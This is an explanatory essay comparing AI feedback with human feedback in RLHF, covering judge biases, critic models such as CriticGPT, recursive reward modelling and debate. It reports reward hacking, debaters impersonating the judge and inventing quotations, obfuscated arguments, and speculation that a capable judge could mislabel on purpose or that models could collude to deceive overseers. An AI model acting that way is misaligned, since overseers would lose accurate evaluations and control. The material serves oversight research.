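
Graded labels are useful only if the feedback model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its judgements became more accurate, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to the range 0.4 to 0.6. This is a large reduction, since a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the two responses' reward scores, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of only 0.41.

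Crowdworkers still judged helpfulness, so a single reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human ones. Bai and colleagues describe the rest of the pipeline as "exactly the same as RLHF".

Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. A difference in instructions weakens this result as evidence for AI judges. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only which answer was more harmless, and they rewarded evasive replies. In the new tests, it told workers to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an equally harmless one that evades. The chatbot trained on human labels was therefore tested against a standard its raters had not been given. Better instructions for those raters might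 also have fixed the evasiveness, in which case it was a tractable limitation under every definition.

AI feedback did not prevent reward hacking either. With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to its replies, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. Using existing datasets in which people had chosen between two answers, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on choices by the largest PaLM 2 model. They then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each reward model. They showed the AI judge every pair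 in both orders and averaged the results, because judges, especially small ones, tended to favour an answer because of its position. People who had not taken part in the training compared the finished policies.

| Comparison | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
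| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scoring against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On a separate test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

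The last row of the table comes from a variant with no reward model. The judge marks each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is the average mark weighted by the judge's own probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y)$$

The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved by training on scores it produced itself.

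*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports work suggesting that many gains from RLAIF come from using a critic much stronger than the model in training, which would make RLAIF mostly a way of copying a better model. The main runs by Lee and colleagues used a much stronger critic, but their self-marked run did not, and neither did a summarising run whose judge was the same size as the policy. That summarising run still produced a model that beat the starting model 68% of the time. A strong critic may therefore help a good deal without fully explaining the gains. The same overview describes findings that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led other researchers to combine human and AI feedback.

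### How often people and AI judges disagree

The disagreement rates already mentioned (up to 10%, 22% and 46%) came from different experiments. With the best prompt for each task, Lee and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on 22% of summaries, 31% of helpfulness comparisons and 28% of harmlessness comparisons. For comparison, human raters in the studies that Casper and colleagues cite disagreed with each other or with the researchers 23% to 37% of the time.

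The AI judge looks about as good as another person on those figures. But for summaries, Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which were presumably easier to judge. They compared the result with a human range of 73% to 77%, which is an estimate for the whole dataset.

How the developer asks for feedback also affects how often AI judges agree with people. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) measured this agreement again on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. AI judges matched the human choice more often when they scored each answer separately than when they compared the two directly. People are more consistent when they compare answers, but copying that format for AI judges may be a mistake.

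The rate at which an AI judge disagrees with people doesn't measure how much those disagreements harm the policy trained on its labels. The smallest judge that Lee and colleagues tried disagreed with people on 37% of summaries, yet the policy trained on its labels did not do significantly worse against the starting model than the policy trained on the largest judge's labels. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", and AI data the reverse, helps explain how this could happen.

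If B is better than A and raters choose wrongly 30% of the time through carelessness, B still wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.85 in the right direction. But if A is longer and an AI judge biased toward length picks it 90% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of about 2.2 in the wrong direction, and a million more labels from the same judge would not correct it. The judge could still have the same overall disagreement rate as the careless raters if it is right about everything except length.

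### The judge's own biases

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length among the known biases of AI judges, along with a preference for whichever answer comes first and for models similar to the judge. Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the two results corrects the position bias fairly well. For example, a judge that gives 70% to whichever answer comes first, and has no other preference, gives each answer an average of exactly 50%.

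The judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove. In training, both answers usually come from the same policy, so the judge can't mark down a rival model's answer, but it can still favour the answer closer to its own style. Over many updates, that would draw the policy towards the judge's style, and a second judge from the same family might not detect the shift. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that RLAIF works even when the policy and its evaluator start from the same model. This is convenient for developers, but the two may then share blind spots.

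Adding a few human labels to the pile does not correct a bias of this kind. Take 10,000 pairs in which the AI judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time, although people would pick it only half the time. If a developer adds 500 human labels, the longer answer still wins 78.6% of the combined set. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to measure the judge's error. The judge labels the 500 human pairs too, which shows that it favours the longer answer by 30 percentage points too much, and subtracting 30 from 80 gives the right figure. Applied to direct preference optimisation, the corrected loss is

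$$\hat{L} = \hat{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\Big]$$

where $\hat{L}_{\text{AI}}$ is the ordinary loss on the AI-labelled data, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ human-labelled pairs, and the weights $w_i$ allow for the two sets of answers having come from different models. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this and a related method outperformed simple mixing and came close to training on clean labels throughout, though some of the "human" labels in these tests came from models standing in for people.

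The correction treats every systematic disagreement between the AI judge and people as the judge's mistake. That is sensible for disagreements about length or politeness. But on a task that people cannot judge well, the people may be wrong, and training with the correction would then remove an accurate judge's influence from the policy.

### Whether this is RLHF

The case for counting AI feedback as RLHF starts from the human contribution that Casper and colleagues point to, which is the judge's training text and prompts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which the model's feedback is based on a constitution of principles that people wrote. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), designers choose principles specific enough to encode at least some of their own preferences.

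The obvious objection to counting RLAIF as RLHF is that no person judges the outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* itself distinguishes RLAIF from RLHF and says that RLAIF has no annotators. Dependence on human-written training text is too broad a test, because every language model learned from such text, even one that has received no feedback. Written principles are a better candidate for human feedback, but writing a rule before seeing an answer is giving an instruction, and feedback normally means a reaction to something.

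When the over-trained chatbot became too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage harshness, and its behaviour seemed to improve. This was human feedback on the model's outputs, although it consisted of a few people's impressions rather than tens of thousands of labels. In a variation called Inverse Constitutional AI, people compare outputs, a language model infers principles from their choices, and a model then applies those principles to new outputs. A reward model does much the same in ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already taken a step towards AI supervision, because its reward comes from a learned model rather than directly from a person.

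Whether AI feedback counts as RLHF depends on the definition. It counts under the overseer definition but not under the unaided-rater one. The pipeline definition requires human feedback, which excludes the AI-labelled runs by Lee and colleagues. Their direct-scoring variant also lacks a reward model. Constitutional AI partly qualifies under the pipeline definition because people supplied 43% of its reward model's comparisons and it started from an RLHF model.

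Lambert, who trains language models, treats this as an engineering question. In an early Interconnects essay, "RLAIF needs a rebrand", Lambert called the method a descendant of RLHF whose optimisation looks quite similar, and described AI feedback as "just another learned function". (The essay also said that Anthropic's system worked without a preference model from human labellers, which was true only of harmlessness.) In the current edition of his book, Lambert describes Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data "for RLHF training", and says that RLHF proceeds as normal once the AI labels exist. Someone who has to run the training can reasonably see it this way, since the same code works with either kind of label, but this view is less helpful to someone who wants to know whose judgement the model has learned to satisfy.

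*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLAIF both as extending the RLHF paradigm and, a little later, as an alternative to traditional RLHF.

### What happens to the limitations

Using an AI model for feedback changes cost the most. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were over ten times cheaper than human ones. By Lambert's 2026 figures, a human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. An AI judge still leaves a trade-off between cost and quality, but most of the effort costs far less. It also eases the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback, since the judge can give a graded probability as easily as a choice. That probability measures the judge's confidence, though,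 which can be high even when the difference between two responses is trivial.

When an AI model supplies the feedback, its ability to judge difficult tasks limits the quality of the labels, and human ability no longer limits them directly. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested their models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than theirs would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the researchers had written the questions and knew the right answers, so the test could not show that a model can judge what people cannot.

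A judge does not have to be able to do the task. A second paper titled *Position*, on training language models to be consistent with themselves (2026), states that for a model to improve by judging itself, good behaviour must be easier to verify than to produce. Summaries and polite refusals probably meet this condition. Long-term plans and novel research arguments meet it much less clearly, and these are the cases where Leike worried about relying on human raters. An AI judge that could assess such work reliably would make the limitation tractable under the overseer definition, but not under the unaided-rater definition.

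Other problems take a different form when a model replaces human raters. A model doesn't get bored or cut corners to earn more per hour, but it repeats its own mistakes, whereas a hundred contractors make partly different ones. Casper and colleagues add that machines can fail together in ways people do not, for example under adversarial attack. Someone who can edit the constitution can change all of the labels, while a malicious rater can corrupt only some. Such an edit is at least visible. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read 16 principles, but nobody can read tens of thousands of private labels and work out their combined effect.

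### Who aligns the judge

Casper and colleagues think AI feedback cannot be a complete solution to alignment because of a bootstrapping problem: somebody must first ensure that the AI judge is aligned. If another AI certifies it, that AI's alignment must be ensured too, and if people certify it, certification is again subject to human limits. Bai and colleagues accept that the judge must be aligned, and say AI supervision might provide oversight of very capable systems if the supervisor keeps pace with their abilities and "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

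The first step may be easier than this suggests. Most of the harmlessness labels came from a pretrained model, a text predictor that nobody had trained to be harmless. Given a principle and some examples, it could predict which answer a decent person would choose, which was enough for labeling. A judge needs to know what people value and report it accurately, but it doesn't need to share those values. Human raters aren't perfectly aligned either, and RLHF has worked tolerably well with them.

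The argument becomes harder to answer as judges get more capable. A judge with aims of its own could deliberately mislabel a small share of answers, and would be least likely to be caught where people could not check. Spot checks against human labels, like those of Xia and colleagues, would catch it only on questions people can answer. So the bootstrapping problem is not really separate from the limit on human evaluation. Instead of judging each difficult answer themselves, people who use AI feedback have to judge whether the AI can be trusted to do it. That might be easier because there is only one judge to study, but nobody has shown that it is.

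### How developers combine the two

AI feedback has not replaced human feedback. Lambert reports that most example answers now come from AI, since strong models write better ones than most people can, but that the situation for preference data is mixed. Academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet leading developers still consider their human preference data a competitive advantage. One method that has done well in research sends the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. This makes economic sense, although it gives people the cases on which they are least reliable.

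Lambert calls industry practice "more opaque" than the research literature, but Nvidia is one of the more open developers. According to Lambert, it trained Nemotron Nano 3 and some related models using human preferences bought from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Anthropic's January 2026 description of AI agents that provoke and judge its models, discussed earlier, suggests that the company uses AI feedback for much of its safety work, but doesn't give the proportions. Developers also use AI judges for rewards other than preferences, such as marking an answer against a list of criteria specific to the prompt.

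Lambert expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expect to add human data as a project grows. Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data gives enough extra control over a product to be worth the money.

### The argument about Claude

A dispute on LessWrong shows how much an argument can depend on what is called RLHF. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, and gave about a 70% chance that most AIs capable of seizing power would end up aligned with humanity "because of RLHF". In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Claude is probably the most visibly well-behaved language model, and that it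 uses significantly less RLHF for alignment than many earlier models, relying on a constitution and AI feedback. Harms therefore took Claude's good behaviour as a sign of RLHF's weakness.

A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that the review had used "RLHF" to mean current methods in general, since it asked what happens if companies build a superintelligence with "roughly the methods we're currently using (RLHF)". On that reading, Claude is a success for the methods under discussion and evidence for the reviewer's side. 1a3orn added that probably nobody at a leading lab still used RLHF in the old sense. Harms agreed that this was a fair point and added a note saying that much of the section might not hold up if 1a3orn was right. Another commenter disagreed, and suggested replacing "RLHF" with other safety techniques throughout the review as a test. That commenter thought the sentences did not consistently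 work after the replacement, so Harms had been reasonable to take the term literally.

Claude's conduct supports RLHF under the overseer definition and a rival method under the unaided-rater definition. Switching between these definitions doesn't require anyone in this exchange to change their mind about how Claude behaves or how Anthropic trained it. Applying the pipeline definition would require knowing how much of Claude's reward model came from human comparisons, and Harms qualified the claim that Claude used less RLHF with "at least back when these details were public".

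Even with the definition settled, Claude would be weak evidence. Anthropic's models differ from other companies' in more than the source of their labels, so their behavior can't be attributed to AI feedback alone. Harms's example of GPT-4o is better. He says it became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval, and that kind of feedback could plausibly have caused the sycophancy.

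Two of his more general objections apply to AI feedback as well as human feedback. He argues that if slaveholders had used RLHF, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. Slaveholders could also have written a constitution, and an AI judge would have applied it more consistently than they would have. He also argues that training teaches a model the accidental features of its data along with the intended lesson, which applies to AI labels at least as much as to human ones. But when he asks whether Claude's constitution has the correct position on population ethics, 1a3orn answers that an AI doesn't need to have solved ethics to be safe to deploy, only to act well in its role and avoid irrecoverable mistakes. The two disagree about how good a model's values have to be, and would still disagree if they stopped using the term RLHF.

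## When AI helps the human judge

A developer who doubts that people can judge a model's work can still use a human judge, rather than another model, and have an AI assistant point out things that the person would have missed. The simplest form of this help is a critique, a written note on what is wrong with an answer.

### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models that OpenAI trained to write critiques by imitating human ones. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game. People who had the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.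 They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote more helpful critiques. This is encouraging because the assistance can improve along with the work it checks. But the models also seemed to detect some flaws that they could not describe, and a rater gets no benefit from those. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear trend for larger models to close this gap between detecting flaws and describing them.

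McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to critique code instead of summaries, using RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, which was easier than ranking critiques of unfamiliar code because they already knew about one real bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model, against it.

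CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit a little, because the people with critiques reviewed only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

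Critic models also report bugs that don't exist. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones, though they still reported more false bugs than contractors working without a critic.

But RLHF trains models on human verdicts, and the evidence that critics improve verdicts is weaker. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a test in which people tried to spot incorrect programs, with or without a critic. The assisted group did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on critic-assisted ratings, because it would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs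 would lead to a better model, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

A little arithmetic shows what the person still contributes. Suppose that a rater working alone misses a bug with probability $m$, that the critic reports it with probability $c$, and that the rater accepts a correct report with probability $v$. If these events are independent, the assisted rater misses the bug with probability

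$$m' = m(1 - cv)$$

With the invented values $m = 0.95$, $c = 0.8$ and $v = 0.9$, the miss rate falls to about 27%. In the earlier example with A and B, that would be low enough for ordinary comparisons to favour the better answer. But the critic will sometimes report a bug that does not exist, and a rater who believes false reports as readily as true ones only passes on the critic's output. Assisted rating still depends on human skill, but in checking reported flaws rather than finding them.

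### What "fundamental" means in the critic paper

McAleese and colleagues write that RLHF is "fundamentally limited" by people's ability to evaluate outputs, and later cite Casper and colleagues for this. They offer critics as a way to "overcome that limitation". They trained those critics with RLHF, took almost all of their data from OpenAI's RLHF pipeline, and intended the critics to help the contractors who label such data. They write that the ideal experiment would compare the models that result from RLHF "with and without critique assistance", so in their usage RLHF with a critic is still RLHF.

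These statements conflict under Casper and colleagues' test, because a limitation is tractable if a form of RLHF overcomes it. Defining RLHF to require unaided raters would remove the conflict, but it would also make "RLHF with critique assistance" a contradiction in terms.

"Fundamental" makes more sense as a description of where the problem lies, since the rest of the procedure depends on the human verdict. Critics are an attempt to fix that problem while keeping the rest of the procedure. The paper's conclusion also suggests a more modest claim, that critics raise the difficulty at which people fail. Neither reading implies that a developer has to abandon RLHF, as "fundamental" does in the 2023 classification.

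### Assistants that need assistants

Critiques are the first step of recursive reward modelling. In the February 2023 talk, Leike described the scheme as a series of levels. Level one is ordinary RLHF, on tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves. Level two covers tasks that people can judge only with the help of an assistant, which has itself learned only level-one tasks. Level three uses an assistant that has learned level-two tasks, and so on.

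Training a bug-finding assistant belongs to level one, and judging a whole code base with its help belongs to level two. An audience discussion pointed out that the assistant may have to write an elaborate test to prove that a bug exists, and that checking the test may also require an assistant. Developers would have to arrange the dependencies so that no assistant ends up checking its own work.

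Knowing when to trust the assistant is harder, because above level one it does work that nobody can judge directly. Leike worried that a model might understand the levels better than its trainers. It could recognise a level-four task during level-three training, infer that nobody can check its answer, and behave however it chooses. He did not know how to prevent this.

An audience member asked why developers should go beyond level two, and Leike agreed that level two would get them very far. He hoped that much alignment research belongs at level two, because a person could confirm its flaws once somebody pointed them out. He was less hopeful about the higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example of work that even existing human institutions may have no good way to evaluate. McAleese and colleagues, who had built a level-one assistant, did not know whether further steps would work.

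### Debate as a way of training

Debate helps the human judge by having two copies of a model compete. Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine that it began as a variant of schemes for breaking a complex question into easier ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training procedure, though people often think of it as a way to get better answers out of finished models. Each copy answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one said the most that was true and useful. One copy gains what the other loses, and the model improves by playing against itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

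In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging objection to the other's answer. This approach assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

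They also compare debate with other kinds of training by replacing the person with a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs true or false:

$$H(q) \qquad\quad \exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\quad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

On the left, the judge answers question $q$ alone. In the middle, an AI finds an answer $x$ and the judge checks it, which corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning from human preferences. On the right, Alice's answer $x$ has to hold up against every possible reply $y$ from Bob. With more rounds, perfect debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

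For instance, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below a trillion. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 paper's only experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see just six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

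Debate with a human judge fits the pipeline definition well. Since people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and letting it decide most debates. All three parts of the pipeline are then present. If $t$ is the transcript of the debate, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1,t) - r_\theta(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

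and with an empty transcript it is the formula for ordinary RLHF. Only what the judge sees has changed. It does matter that the policy writes the transcript as well as the answers, because training then rewards persuasive arguing too.

Researchers who study debate tend to treat RLHF as the rival method. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge for one answer, which is wrong half the time. But the version of debate Sam Bowman describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* seems to deserve the name "human feedback" more than most RLHF does. The hope is that the person will end up fully understanding why the answer is correct and defer very little to the model.

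### Whether debate helps a judge

Most experiments have tested whether assistance makes a judge more accurate, without training any model on the verdicts. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. According to McAleese and colleagues, the people and the model together were more accurate than either alone. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

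A debater in that setting can win by quoting the story, so some of the benefit may come from showing the judge hidden evidence. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, and found smaller and more mixed gains on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference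 in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In a later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team added a mathematics setting and described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. In their first paper, they also found that rebuttals neither helped nor hurt, and that one critique provided almost all the benefit. If that holds generally, a developer who only wants better ratings from a fixed model might as well use a critic like the one McAleese and colleagues built.

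Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a chain similar to Leike's levels but made entirely of AIs, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. They measured capability in Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point gap normally gives the weaker player about one win in eleven. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9% and 14% of the time with three other forms of oversight, such as looking for backdoors in code. These rates fall when the overseen system is stronger. The estimates assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

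### Training on the verdicts

A judge who can handle ordinary arguments may struggle with those from a model trained to win debates. Testing this requires training the debaters, which fewer experiments have done. An early attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, with debaters that had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

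In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in the debate training. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice, then criticised it in the role of Bob. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes accepting the solution, and Bob's was the remaining share.

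When the researchers left Bob out, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers collapsed. With Bob present, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
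|---|---|
| AI judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| AI judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary AI judge and a perfect check. The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability is probably more useful, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions did not help, because Bob was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened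 the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for part of the damage.

The same researchers separately trained Bob with the right answers. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the true verdict, so an honest assistant can apparently identify the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge.

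Other results differ on how much the contest itself matters. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate even as critics increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts, and found that optimising against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Choosing among attempts cannot turn up tactics that a model would almost never try, which may explain part of the difference.

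The judges in these training experiments were AIs, so the results are indirect evidence about people. A person might not fall for an impersonation of the judge, but might fall for something else. One OpenAI experiment in Leike's 2024 talk did include people at the end. It trained a model to solve primary-school maths problems in a way that a small AI verifier could check, while a "sneaky" model tried to get wrong solutions accepted. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at telling them apart. So training can make answers easier for people to judge, at least on easy problems whose answers the developer already has.

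### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a judge who never makes a mistake about a simple claim can reach the wrong verdict in a debate. Barnes and Christiano described the reason, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in *Debate update* in 2020 after running debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false answer, and both debaters know that it contains a mistake, but neither knows where.

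Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$, and none above $X$ either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debate continues by splitting the range, it will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will correctly accept that step. In a 1,000-step argument with one flaw, a debate that follows a single path to a randomly chosen step exposes the flaw 0.1% of the time.

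Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But they could construct similar arguments without an obvious warning sign for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments are often long too, and a dishonest opponent can always object that they must contain an error somewhere. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

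One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but for a large change to a program, they would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. Debate was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need to write everything out.

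*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error.

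Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always keep a dishonest Alice's reward small. Doing so takes computing effort comparable to Alice's, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts.

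The price is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting every step slightly. The protocol guarantees a win for honesty only when the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. This argument has $\rho = 4$, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be true has $\rho = 100$, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to a 100% doubt about its conclusion. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks quickly as $\rho$ grows.

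A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. According to the abstract, the protocol mitigates the problem. To deal with dishonest arguments, it also rejects correct but delicate ones, which is safe but not always useful. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The theorem also treats human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers count as correct by definition, so it offers no protection if people are wrong about the simple claims at the end. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with reinforcement learning. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but their subtitle still describes the result as a study of "incentive misalignment".

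Barnes and Christiano also suggest finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion through argument. An experienced physicist often knows that an approach is wrong long before being able to prove it to a lay person. If a model's knowledge is like this, debate may never reveal it.

### Whether the limit is removed or moved

AI assistance removes the limit on human evaluation for some tasks. If one short test exposes a bug in a program, the human judge no longer needs to find the bug, because a good critic can point it out. For other tasks, assistance moves the limit, because people still fail when no assistant can locate the flaw, when the assistant cannot explain it in terms they understand, or when they believe a false objection. Obfuscated arguments cause the first kind of failure, which a more careful judge would not prevent.

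Casper and colleagues list people's vulnerability to being misled as a separate fundamental limitation, and AI assistance does less to address it. A critic can warn a rater about a misleading answer, but it can also mislead the rater, and debate rewards both sides for being persuasive. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent can keep this under control for a while, with the right restrictions, but not that the problem goes away.

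| Definition of RLHF | Does assisted human rating count? | People cannot judge difficult tasks well | People can be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided-rater | No | Fundamental, however well assistance works | Fundamental |
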